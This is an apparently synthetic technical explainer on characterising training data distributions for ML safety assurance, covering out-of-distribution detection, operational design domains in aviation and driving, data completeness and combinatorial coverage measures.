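# Describing a training data distribution so that out-of-distribution inputs can be recognised

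## What a training distribution is and what lies outside it

Developers build a machine-learning model by fitting a function to examples instead of writing out rules. To build a traffic-sign classifier, for example, they collect thousands of labelled photographs and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal parameters until it labels nearly all of them correctly. They then use further photographs from the same collection to estimate how often the classifier errs. That estimate applies on the road only if the classifier receives the same sort of photographs there. Developers of safety-related systems therefore try to describe what their training data cover and to add a monitor that flags inputs outside that range. Research on such monitors is called out-of-distribution detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to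 2017 and describes the problem as overlapping heavily with older ones such as anomaly detection and novelty detection.

Most training rests on the assumption that every input, during training and in use, is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. This is called the closed-world assumption, and the training distribution is the distribution from which, under this assumption, the training examples came. Nobody observes it directly, and it reflects how people gathered the data as much as the world itself. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that some scenes are too expensive or too dangerous to record, so datasets over-represent the rest. The training distribution can therefore differ from the conditions of use even if the world has not changed.

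An in-distribution (ID) input is one that could plausibly have come from the training distribution. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution, or from a region that the training distribution hardly covers. "Plausibly" and "hardly" must be defined numerically before a machine can apply these definitions.

### Density, support and level set

Suppose each input is a single number, such as the air temperature when a camera took a picture. The distribution assigns a probability to every range of temperatures. Its density, p(x), is the probability per degree near x, so the area under the density curve over a range equals the probability of that range. The support is the smallest closed region that contains all the probability.

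The support looks like the natural border, and some work adopts it. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) counts an input as OOD only if the training distribution could not possibly have generated it. This is workable for a distribution that stops somewhere, such as one spread evenly between 0 and 30 °C. It fails for the most familiar distribution of all, the Gaussian or bell curve. With x measured in standard deviations from the mean, the Gaussian density is

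p(x) = (1/√(2π)) · exp(−x²/2),

which becomes minute as x grows but never reaches zero. The support is the whole number line. A reading forty standard deviations from the mean, which in practice would mean a broken thermometer, lies inside it, and a monitor built on the strict definition would never reject anything.

The usual substitute is a density level set, the region where the density exceeds a chosen value τ. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the smallest region C = {x : p(x) > τ} that has probability of at least 1 − α, where α is between 0 and 1. For a standard Gaussian and α = 0.05, the region runs from −1.96 to +1.96, and τ is about 0.058, compared with a peak density of 0.399. Setting α to zero gives the full support, and raising it towards one shrinks the region to the peak. *A comparative simulation study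 of data-driven methods for estimating density level sets* (2014) calls a level set with α close to zero the "effective support". The definition relies on what Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption, that a small, bounded region holds most of the probability even when the tails are infinite.

By construction, 5% of ordinary inputs fall outside the region. The developer chooses this share, which is called the false exclusion rate. A level set also doesn't show why an input is improbable. Ruff and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution of cats. A dog comes from a different distribution, whereas a LaPerm is a rare breed of cat. Both lie in low-density regions, so a density threshold treats them alike.

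### A sample does not fix a region

All of this assumed a known density, but a developer has only a finite list of examples. Taken literally, the region these examples occupy consists of the examples themselves, so any new input that is not an exact duplicate lies outside it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) remark in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only the training data themselves are indisputably in-distribution. Anyone who wants the region to include new inputs has to make some assumption about how far an input can be from the examples and still count as in-distribution.

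The Devroye–Wise estimator, the oldest general recipe for estimating the support, places a ball of radius r around every example and takes the union of the balls. Suppose the examples are temperatures of 10, 12, 13 and 21 °C. A radius of 0.4 gives four separate intervals, a radius of 1 gives two, from 9 to 14 and from 20 to 22, and a radius of 4 gives a single interval from 6 to 25. Whether 17 °C counts as familiar therefore depends on the radius, which is an assumption that the four readings alone do not settle. Another possible assumption is that the support is convex, meaning that it has no gaps or dents. The natural estimate is then the convex hull of the sample, as *A fully data-driven method for estimating the shape of a point cloud* (2014) notes. Here that is everything from 10 to 21 °C.

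Statistical theory offers some guidance on the radius, but the guidance brings in a further unknown. Cholaquidis, Moreno and Pateiro-López (2023), in *On standardness*, cite the condition that r should exceed

(2 ln n / (n δ ω))^(1/d),

where n is the number of examples, d the number of dimensions and ω the volume of a ball of radius one in d dimensions. The constant δ measures how much probability the distribution guarantees in any small ball centred on its support, relative to the volume of the ball. Sharp spikes and thinly populated corners make it small. For 1,000 examples spread evenly over an interval of length one, δ is 1/2 and the radius has to exceed about 0.014. For 1,000 examples spread evenly over a unit square, δ is 1/4 and the radius has to exceed about 0.13.

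In these two cases δ follows from the known shape, but for a real dataset it has to be estimated from the data. Cholaquidis and colleagues give an estimator that converges to the right value if a positive δ exists. They also prove that no finite sample can establish whether one exists, because an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can create or remove it.

Other methods look for the region directly, without estimating the density, but they still need an assumption. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, look for a "simple" region such that a new draw from the distribution falls outside it with at most a preset probability. Countless regions meet that requirement, including very contorted ones, so the choice among them depends on what is assumed to count as "simple".

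### Changes of appearance and changes of content

Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Distinguishing these two ways requires the labels as well as the inputs, so let x be an input and y its correct label.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the rule connecting inputs to labels, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and must then work at night. A stop sign keeps the same label in the dark, so a correct answer exists, though the model may not find it. In a semantic shift, new kinds of content appear. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes a driving system that encounters a bicycle but has no bicycle category. Every label the classifier can give is wrong, so the only correct behaviour is to decline to answer.

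Usage of the term "semantic shift" varies. Hodge and colleagues also apply it to cases where the inputs stay the same but their labels change, which they call concept shift. If a road authority gave an existing sign a new meaning, photographs of the sign would look the same as before, so a monitor that examines only the inputs could not detect the change.

Yang and colleagues observe that most work on OOD detection aims at semantic shift. But *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that existing methods rely heavily on differences in appearance, so they can reject images of familiar categories merely because they look different. Part of the difficulty is that similarity in pixels is a poor guide to similarity in meaning. For example, a dog whose fur resembles a particular cat's may be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than a cat of another breed is.

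Distribution shift is a relation between two distributions, but a monitor has to judge inputs one at a time. If a tenth of the training images show rain and the car then moves to a city where half the images do, the distribution has shifted even though no single image is unfamiliar. The error rate may well rise if the model is weaker in rain. Detecting this kind of shift requires statistics over many inputs.

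### The declared domain, the data and the model

Three regions of input space are easy to run together, because a well-made system would have them coincide.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which developers declare the system is designed to work, usually written as parameters with permitted ranges. Developers choose it before any data exist. The region that the data cover must be estimated statistically, and its boundaries are uncertain for the reasons just described. The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular model gives acceptable answers. Guérin and colleagues define it for a classifier f as the set of inputs where f(x) equals the true label. Two models trained on the same data will generally have different scopes.

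Hodge and colleagues illustrate the gaps between these regions with a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe.

- A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the ODD. Nobody promised that the detector would read it, and the car needs to recognise that it has left the conditions for which the safety claims hold.
- A rare European sign lies inside the ODD but appears in only a handful of training images, so the model may not have learned it. The promise covers the sign and the data barely do. Collecting more examples is the obvious remedy.
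- The model may also have failed to learn some particular sign because the developers tuned the training settings for the best overall score. The fault then lies in how they built the model, and more photographs of the same sort need not cure it.

Hodge and colleagues describe both the rare sign and the unlearned sign as OOD with respect to the model. Guérin and colleagues' terms are more useful here because they distinguish the two. Misclassifying an unlearned sign that has many examples in the training data is an in-distribution error, because the sign resembles the training data and the model still gets it wrong. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data has no basis for flagging it. Such errors occur even on the training set. Their image classifier, a standard network called ResNet-34, misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

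Models are also often correct on inputs that differ from their training data. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, by increasing factors. Accuracy fell from 0.937 on the originals to 0.804 at factor 2, 0.552 at factor 3 and 0.379 at factor 4. They found no principled way to decide at which factor the images become OOD. At factor 2, a monitor that rejected every image would discard about four correct answers for each error it prevented. How well unfamiliarity predicts error has to be measured for each system.

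In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) study a network that locates the corners of a runway in camera images. Following draft guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, they propose three separate checks during flight: whether conditions are within the operational design domain (ODD), whether several models disagree about the output, and whether the network has found enough of the features that matter for the task, such as runway edges. An image can pass the first two checks and fail the third. They, too, call this third failure "out-of-model-scope", though their check directly tests the network's internal features and only indirectly tests whether the answer is right.

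### From a dataset to a decision

Developers first declare the conditions a system is fit for, such as air temperatures from 0 to 35 °C for a camera system. They then collect examples and check for declared conditions that are missing and examples that fall outside the declaration. Next they choose how to represent an input. If it consists of a few measured quantities, they can use the numbers directly. For images, monitors usually work in feature space, the space of internal activations with which the network represents its inputs.

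The developers fit a description of the data in that representation and use it to derive an OOD score, which is meant to rise as inputs become less like the training examples. A common choice, which Ruff and colleagues give, is the negative logarithm of the estimated density. The developers then choose a threshold based on the false exclusion rate they are prepared to accept. For a rate of 5%, they can score 1,000 examples known to be in-distribution and set the threshold at the value that 50 of the scores exceed. In operation, the monitor scores each new input and rejects it if the score is above the threshold.

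Suppose the recorded temperatures follow a Gaussian with a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C. If x is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, the score is x²/2 + 0.919, and the 5% threshold, at x = 1.96, is 2.84. A picture taken at 19 °C scores 1.42 and passes. One taken at 24 °C scores 3.45, so the monitor rejects it, although 24 °C is well inside the declared range and the model might have handled the picture correctly. The monitor accepts only temperatures from about 7 to 23 °C, so the developers have either declared too wide a range or collected too little data to cover it, and no choice of threshold can fix either problem.

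A system also needs a way to respond after it rejects an input. Hodge and colleagues list human intervention, safe fallback mechanisms, and later updates to the data and the model among the possible responses. They advise planning for these before the system's architecture is settled.

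## Declaring the operating conditions as parameters and ranges

The operational design domain (ODD) comes before the data, so it records the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Developers later use its parameters and ranges to decide which data to collect and which inputs the system should refuse. Other methods derive a domain from existing data, so developers cannot use it to find out whether the data lack something the system needs.

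### From driving automation to machine-learning components

The term comes from the car industry. SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses it in J3016, which classifies driving systems by how much of the driving they take over. A system may be able to steer and brake by itself only on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather, so its classification means little unless the manufacturer also declares those conditions.

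EASA adapted the J3016 definition in a concept paper on machine learning in aviation, which is guidance and not yet regulation. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a given machine-learning component is "specifically designed to function as intended", including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. J3016 applies the term to a whole driving system or one of its features, whereas EASA applies it to a component inside a larger system and calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain. Aircraft designers already record the operational domain, but EASA considers these records too coarse to guide the collection of training data.

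The component's ranges can differ from the system's. EASA expects them to be narrower in some cases, for example when the system must operate in weather too bad for the model to perform well enough. In exceptional cases, they can be wider, if the extra data improve the model's performance.

### Ranges, linking rules and frequencies

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues sort the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the world outside the aircraft, such as temperature, wind or dust. Operational parameters describe the aircraft itself, such as altitude, airspeed or pitch angle. System health parameters describe the faults the component has to tolerate, such as a failed sensor or a damaged control surface.

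A range for each parameter defines a box with as many dimensions as there are parameters. The real domain is usually only part of that box, because the parameters depend on one another. Snow may be permitted and 30 °C may be permitted, but the two do not occur together. EASA accordingly lets the range of one parameter depend on the value of another. A complete declaration then has the form

D = {x : aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every parameter i, and gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every linking rule j},

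where aᵢ and bᵢ are the limits of parameter i and each gⱼ expresses a dependency between parameters. A monitor that checks only the ranges accepts every impossible combination in the box.

Both EASA and Kaakai and colleagues also want the declaration to state how often the conditions occur, at least where this matters. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a formula that shows why. For a model f with a finite set of possible inputs X, the probability of failure is

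Pr(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x), summed over all x in X,

where 1_f(x) is 1 if the model answers x wrongly and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is the probability of meeting x in use. Suppose a model errs on 1% of dry scenes and 5% of rainy ones. When the car of the previous section moves from a place where a tenth of the scenes are rainy to one where half are, the model's overall error rate rises from 1.4% to 3%. The declared range, "dry or rainy", is the same in both cases.

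### A flight envelope as an example

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the approach with a flight envelope, the set of combinations of altitude and airspeed at which an aircraft should operate. They give airspeed as a Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound. The figures are hypothetical, but they show how a domain changes from the aircraft level to the model level.

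The component in the example handles only take-off. Its domain covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 ft. The lower altitude limit is negative because some runways lie below sea level. A rule linking speed and altitude excludes the corner of this domain at Mach 0 and 15,000 ft. Each value is within its range, but an aircraft at Mach 0 is standing on a runway, and there are no runways at 15,000 ft.

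Kaakai and colleagues do not give an equation for the cut, but an invented one shows how it works. Suppose the aircraft uses no airport above 10,000 ft, and the minimum speed rises steadily from there to Mach 0.2 at 15,000 ft. With h for altitude in feet, the rule above 10,000 ft is

Mach ≥ 0.2 · (h − 10,000) / 5,000.

At 14,000 ft the minimum is Mach 0.16. A reading of Mach 0.1 at that altitude passes both range checks and fails the rule.

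The model has a smaller domain than the component that contains it. In the example, the developers have too few records of take-offs from below sea level to train on, so they set a lower limit of 0 ft for the model. The component must still handle take-offs from lower runways, so it has to recognise these inputs and pass them to another function instead of the model. Because the shortage of data changed the declared range, the order of work is less strict than "declare first, collect afterwards" suggests.

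Experience in service can also change the declared range. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the developers meant to exclude these aircraft and should have said so, or they overlooked a requirement and have to extend the range, which in the example means raising it to Mach 0.5.

### Six categories of data

Kaakai and colleagues use the declared domain to sort data into six categories. The examples below apply to the model, which has a floor of 0 ft.

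| Category | Where the data lie | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, away from its border, and correctly recorded | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Edge case | On the border, with one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Corner case | At a corner, with several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of an error in handling the data | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, entered as 2,000 ft |
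| Novelty | Inside the declared domain, although a parameter missing from the list would have excluded them | A permitted speed and altitude in unusually warm air |

The formal definition of a corner case requires "at least one" parameter to be at its limit, which would include every edge case, but all the examples have two parameters at their limits. A corner case can also be infeasible, like the aircraft standing still at 15,000 ft, in which case it counts as an outlier.

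A reading's category depends on whether it is compared with the model's domain or the component's, so calling it "outside the domain" is incomplete without saying which domain. Mach 0.1 at 0 ft is an edge case for the model but nominal for the component, whose range extends down to −1,300 ft. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft is an outlier for the model but a corner case for the component.

Most of these categories have a corresponding check. A monitor can compare readings with the declared limits to find outliers, and engineers can deliberately test the model at edges and corners. Inliers are harder to detect, because an incorrect altitude reading of 2,000 ft looks the same as a correct one. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing the reading with an independent source, such as a second instrument of a different type.

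### The parameter nobody listed

Novelty is the most serious category because it marks a gap in the declaration itself. (In research on OOD detection the word usually has the opposite sense, an input that visibly differs from the training data.)

In the flight-envelope example, the missing parameter is air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft flying at the same speed has a lower Mach number. Kaakai and colleagues imagine an aircraft at 14,000 ft flying at a speed that would have been Mach 0.3 in the air where the developers collected their data. In warmer air, its instruments show Mach 0.225. The altitude and Mach number both look ordinary, so the model gives the response it learned for Mach 0.225 in cooler air, which is wrong for this flight.

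The size of the effect is exaggerated. The speed of sound grows with the square root of the absolute temperature, so a drop from Mach 0.3 to 0.225 would require air 1.78 times as hot in kelvin. If the air at 14,000 ft is at −13 °C, a rise of 30 °C lowers Mach 0.3 only to about 0.28. Whatever the size of the drop, the same two inputs now require a different response, as in the concept shift of the previous section, and a monitor that receives only those two inputs cannot detect the change.

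In the cargo aircraft example, the declared limit is too low. Each take-off above Mach 0.4 exposes the error, because the monitor flags the reading and an engineer can investigate. A missing parameter produces no such signal. Kaakai and colleagues observe that if the system could detect these data in operation, the developers would already have listed the relevant parameter.

They see checking the model's output as a partial remedy. If the missing parameter causes a response outside the plausible range, the system can discard it and switch to a fallback, but the check misses wrong responses within that range. The main defence is therefore to search thoroughly for parameters during development and to analyse records from service. EASA likewise provides for adding a novelty to the ODD after analysis. Once temperature is on the list, either a monitor can reject the warm flight as an outlier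 or the developers have to collect data for that condition.

### From the declaration to requirements on the data

A data-collection team needs more than a list of conditions to know what to record. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a six-stage process for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. In the third stage, developers use the safety requirements and the description of the operating environment to set requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy.

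In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied the whole process to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They deliberately kept the domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear lane markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Even this domain led to 20 data requirements.

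Relevance means that the data match the intended conditions. In one AMLAS example, images must be taken from a camera position that represents the one on the vehicle, which excludes aerial views of roads. Borg and colleagues adopted this requirement and added others, including that no image may show more than one pedestrian.

Completeness means that the data span the measurable dimensions of the domain. For a car that operates at all hours, AMLAS suggests collecting images in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight and by street light. Borg and colleagues started from older requirements for a "sufficient" range of examples and replaced that word with specifics wherever they could. Their data had to include pedestrians at every speed from standing still to 15 km/h and at every distance from 10 to 100 m.

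Balance concerns how the examples are distributed. AMLAS cites a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients although doctors would use it for both sexes. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues required fair representation by gender and age, but the simulator's catalogue of figures limited them, since all its road workers are men and all its children are boys.

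Accuracy covers measurement and labelling. In SMIRK, the box drawn around a pedestrian must contain the whole figure and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does.

To meet these requirements, Borg and colleagues built a grid of scenarios. For pedestrians crossing the road, they combined four speeds, seven angles, ten distances and two directions, which gives 560 scenarios. In another 56, the pedestrian walks along the road. They ran all 616 scenarios with each of eight pedestrian figures, for a total of 4,928 runs.

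Because the requirements are numerical, anyone can compare them with the grid. The speeds in the grid are 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s. The fastest, 14.4 km/h, is close to the declared limit, but the grid has no stationary pedestrians, which both the domain and the completeness requirement include. The grid is even, but the number of images per speed is not, because the simulator saves ten images per second. A pedestrian who walks 90 m along the road appears in about 900 images at 1 m/s and about 225 at 4 m/s, so slow walkers dominate that part of the training distribution.

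The declared domain and the training data also differ by design. Borg and colleagues used three of the eight figures, all adults, in the data for developing the model, and kept that set separate from their test data. The child is therefore in the ODD but not in the development data. SMIRK has a second safety requirement, to reject false detections that do "not resemble the training data". This is meant to stop the car from braking for a traffic cone. But the car does not brake when SMIRK rejects a detection, so a monitor that rejected the child as too unlike the three adults would suppress braking when it was needed. Including the child in the ODD does not prevent this, because the monitor compares images only with the training data.

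### Where a list of parameters stops working

The approach works well where instruments measure the parameters directly. A program can check an altitude and a Mach number against the take-off domain with only a few comparisons. It needs no training data, density estimate or statistical threshold, and an engineer can verify it line by line. The check can go wrong only if a reading is faulty or the declaration itself is wrong. SMIRK includes a small check of this kind, which applies rules based on common sense and physics, for example that pedestrians do not fly.

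Pai treats the ODD as a description of the model's input space, which consists of images if the model receives images. Each SMIRK image has 752 × 480 (360,960) pixels. Conditions such as "clear daytime weather" and "at most one pedestrian" describe the scene in front of the camera. Countless different images fit them, because they don't specify what the pedestrian wears or carries, how the shadows fall or what stands in the field behind.

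SMIRK avoids this difficulty because every image comes from a script. The simulator can show only the eight figures in its catalogue, so the list of possible pedestrians is complete. No such catalogue exists outside a simulator. The same limitation affects the objects for which the car should not brake. Borg and colleagues represented them with a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder, which leave out deer and windblown plastic sheeting. They concluded that synthetic data particularly limit the validity of such negative examples.

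One reply is that developers can declare properties of the image as well as of the scene. EASA proposes brightness, contrast and the blur caused by camera vibration as additional parameters. A program can compute all of them from the pixels, so rule-based checking becomes possible again. These checks catch a dazzled or shaking camera, but they put almost no limit on what the image shows. If brightness is the average pixel value and contrast is the standard deviation, randomly shuffling the pixels of a road scene turns it into noise without changing either. A measure of blur might detect the shuffled image, but it would not detect a sharp, well-lit photograph of a kitchen.

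Developers can go further and declare what must be visible. Examples include "clear lane markings" in the SMIRK domain and the check for runway edges that Valentin and colleagues propose for landing. EASA acknowledges that some parameters, especially in computer vision, need a "semantic approach", based on meaning, and it asks subject experts to review them. Such a requirement excludes the kitchen, but no instrument measures whether markings are clear. People can judge this image by image during development, but in operation the system needs another piece of software to do it, most likely a second trained model. That model is dependable only on inputs resembling its own training data, so it also needs a way to recognise out-of-distribution inputs. This may be a more manageable problem, since finding painted lines is easier than recognising every pedestrian.

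There is also no way to know that the list is complete. AMLAS describes a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly expect of a component and the requirements they write down, and it states that a complete set of concrete requirements is very hard to formalise in an open environment. Every omitted condition is a potential novelty in the sense of Kaakai and colleagues. Images have one advantage over the two numbers in the flight envelope. The altitude and Mach number did not indicate the air temperature, but snow on a field is visible in an image even if nobody listed it. A monitor that compares whole images with the training data may therefore detect a condition that the declaration omits.

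## Checking whether the data fill the declared domain

Developers can compare the dataset with the declared domain. EASA asks that the dataset be complete, meaning that it covers the whole ODD to the degree that the data requirements specify. It should also be representative, meaning that its key characteristics have much the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive in use.

### One property without the other

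Suppose a camera system will spend 90% of its time in dry weather, 9.99% in rain and 0.01% in snow. One team collects 300 images of each. Its dataset is complete, because it contains every condition, but it is unrepresentative, because snow is more than 3,000 times as common as it will be in service. A second team draws 1,000 images at random from real operation. Its dataset will be roughly representative, but it is probably incomplete, because the probability that it has no image of snow is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%.

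EASA commissioned a two-year study of such questions from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), treats the conflict as unavoidable because a model learns rare cases properly only if developers amplify them, which distorts the proportions of the data.

Developers can reduce the conflict by training on the even dataset, measuring the error rate for each condition and weighting each rate by how often its condition occurs, as in Pai's formula. If the model errs on 1% of dry images, 5% of rainy ones and 20% of snowy ones, the plain average over the even dataset is 8.7%, while the weighted rate is 1.4%. But the calculation requires the true frequencies, and the consortium points out that nobody can judge either property objectively without knowing the full extent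 and distribution of the conditions.

"Completeness" also has an older meaning in data management, the absence of blank fields. One common measure is 1 − T/N, where T is the number of records with at least one missing value and N is the total number of records. A table describing 1,000 dry-weather images with every field filled in gets the maximum score of 1, even though it includes no images of rain or snow.

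### Counting combinations

Checking conditions one at a time can miss a problem that depends on several of them. A model may handle rain by day and dry roads at night, yet fail when headlights reflect off a wet road. Software testers have long tested combinations of settings to find such problems. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes how to apply this method to machine learning, using features of the data in place of a program's settings.

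*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives the basic measure. For a dataset D, the t-way combinatorial coverage is

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where Uᵗ is the set of all valid combinations of values for t parameters, Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in D, and the bars denote the number of members.

A declaration with six parameters, each divided into five values, has 5⁶ = 15,625 full combinations. Three parameters can be chosen from six in 20 ways, and each choice allows 5³ = 125 combinations of values, which makes 2,500 triples. Two parameters can be chosen in 15 ways, with 25 combinations each, which makes 375 pairs. Each record has a value for all six parameters and so covers 15 pairs, which means that covering all 375 takes at least 25 records.

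Twenty-five are in fact enough. Number the values of each parameter from 0 to 4. For each of the 25 possible choices of two numbers a and b from 0 to 4, create one record with the values

a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b,

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. Any two of these six entries determine a and b, so each pair of values appears in exactly one record.

| Combinations of | Total number | Covered by one record | Covered by the 25 records |
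|---|---|---|---|
| 1 parameter | 30 | 6 | 30 (100%) |
| 2 parameters | 375 | 15 | 375 (100%) |
| 3 parameters | 2,500 | 20 | 500 (20%) |
| 6 parameters | 15,625 | 1 | 25 (0.16%) |

Complete pairwise coverage therefore leaves 80% of the triples unseen. The data may include low sun on a wet road, low sun through a dirty windscreen, and a wet road through a dirty windscreen, but never all three together. If the glare becomes blinding only when all three occur together, the data contain no example of it. Coverage also measures only whether a combination appears, not how often. Each pair in this design has a single example, which may be enough to expose a fault in a conventional program but is rarely enough for a model to learn from.

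Covering the same combinations of conditions takes many more records from real operation than from a designed set. If two conditions are independent and each holds in 1% of records, they occur together in one record out of 10,000 on average. A team would need to draw about 30,000 records at random for a 95% chance of including that pair at least once.

The result also depends on how developers list the combinations. They must remove impossible ones, such as snow at 30 °C, or no dataset can reach 100%. Omitting values makes the score too high. For example, the SMIRK grid for crossing pedestrians contains every combination of its own values, so it scores 100%, but it covers only 80% of the speeds if the missing stationary pedestrians count as a fifth speed. A parameter missing from the list does not affect the score. Developers must also divide continuous parameters into intervals, and a gap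 narrower than an interval does not lower the score.

### Comparing training data with data from operation

When a system is already running, at least in a trial, developers can compare its training data with what it actually encounters. Lanus and colleagues extended combinatorial coverage for this purpose. Set-difference combinatorial coverage takes the combinations that appear in one dataset and computes the share that another dataset lacks:

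SDCCᵗ(D_T, D_S) = |D_Tᵗ \ D_Sᵗ| / |D_Tᵗ|.

Here D_S stands for the training data, D_T for the data from operation, and the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". Despite its name, the measure rises as coverage gets worse. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that the value is 0 when every combination in the first dataset also occurs in the second, and 1 when the two datasets have no combinations in common.

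Suppose the training data contain five combinations of light and weather: dry day, rainy day, dry dusk, dry night and rainy night. In operation, the system encounters a dry day, a rainy day, a rainy dusk and a snowy night. Two of these four combinations are absent from the training data, so the measure is 0.5. Swapping the two datasets gives 0.6, because three of the five training combinations have not occurred in operation, which is a much smaller worry.

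The measure weights rare and common combinations equally. If 1,000 scenes from operation include 19 at rainy dusk and one on a snowy night, only 2% of the scenes have a combination missing from training, but the measure is still 0.5. To estimate risk, developers need both numbers and the error rate on those 20 scenes, since a model that has learned dusk and rain separately may handle them together.

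The measure would be more useful with evidence that it predicts errors. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* reports that Lanus and colleagues used the measure to analyse the failures of machine-learning models and found that a dataset with greater coverage led to a better-performing model. But datasets with greater coverage are often larger, so a comparison between datasets of equal size is needed to separate the benefit of covering more combinations from the benefit of having more examples.

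### Finding the broadest gaps

A team can't tell from a coverage score what to collect next, and a list of missing combinations can be too long to read. If no record combines low sun with a dirty windscreen, then 5⁴ = 625 full combinations are missing in the six-parameter example. Asudeh and colleagues (2019) devised a search that finds the shared cause instead of listing every missing combination. As the MLEAP Consortium explains, a pattern fixes some parameters and leaves the others open. "Low sun and dirty windscreen, anything else" is a pattern that fixes two parameters. Its parents are the patterns that leave one of those two open, here "low sun" and "dirty windscreen".

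The developer chooses a threshold k, and a pattern is uncovered if fewer than k records match it. Fixing another parameter cannot increase the number of matches, so every more specific version of an uncovered pattern is also uncovered. The search therefore reports only the maximal uncovered patterns, meaning those for which freeing any one of their fixed parameters would make them covered.

Under this definition, the search results for the 25-record design depend heavily on k. With k = 1, every pair is present and the search returns the 2,000 missing triples. With k = 2, it returns all 375 pairs instead, because each pair has only one record while each single value has five.

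Checking every pattern soon becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Each parameter can take one of five values or stay open, so six parameters give 6⁶ = 46,656 patterns, and twenty would give about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Asudeh and colleagues proposed three ways to avoid checking most of them. The first starts with the most general patterns and works down, which is slow if the data have few gaps. The second starts with full combinations and works up, which is slow if most of them are missing. The third follows one branch at a time to its end, and its speed depends less on how many combinations are missing.

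The consortium found no published implementation, so it wrote its own software. It first tried the method on a public table of 891 *Titanic* passengers, using their sex, their class and whether they survived, with k set to 223, 446 and 669 (a quarter, a half and three quarters of the passengers). At 669, even the 577 men are too few, so the search stops at single values and reveals little. At 446, the 342 survivors are too few. At 223, the men and the survivors are both large enough groups, and the search reports the 109 male survivors as a gap.

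The consortium found the method promising for describing a dataset in general terms, but inconvenient because the search has to be rerun for each threshold. The trial also shows why an expert has to interpret the output. Few men appear among the survivors because few men survived, and collecting more data would not change that. In a driving dataset, snowy nights might equally be scarce because the climate is mild or because the team did not drive when it snowed. The search returns the same pattern in both cases, but only the second is a fault in the data.

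### What the MLEAP trials found

All these measures require each record to have a list of attributes. The consortium also tested methods that use the data more directly, on three aviation tasks with very different inputs.

- ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It looks up its instructions in tables with about 600 million entries, and developers want to replace the tables, which take up 2 GB, with a small neural network.
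- An inspection system finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft.
- A speech recogniser transcribes air traffic control radio in several accents. Its target is a word error rate of 10%.

Before the trials, the consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. Some are technical requirements, such as the number of input dimensions or the robustness the system needs. Others are steps in preparing the data, such as sampling and labelling, or further qualities of the data, such as how balanced and up to date they are. An ideal method would measure the effect of each factor separately.

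The tables should have been easy to check because their domain is fully known. The consortium used principal component analysis, which projects high-dimensional data onto the few directions in which they vary most. It found vertical lines of points with clear gaps between them, rather than the even cloud it expected. Nearly all the variation lay along a single direction. Differences in units may explain this, since distances run to 60,760 ft while angles stay between −π and π. The consortium listed normalisation as something it still had to check.

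Counting distinct values was more informative than the projection. The distance between the aircraft takes only 39 values in the data, so neighbouring values are about 1,600 ft apart on average. The consortium concluded that this coarse grid probably caused the gaps. The data may contain every entry the lookup tables need and still be incomplete for a network that replaces the tables, because the network will also receive the distances in between. Counting can also reveal a mismatch with the declared domain. The documented domain lists nine permitted values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, but the data contain ten.

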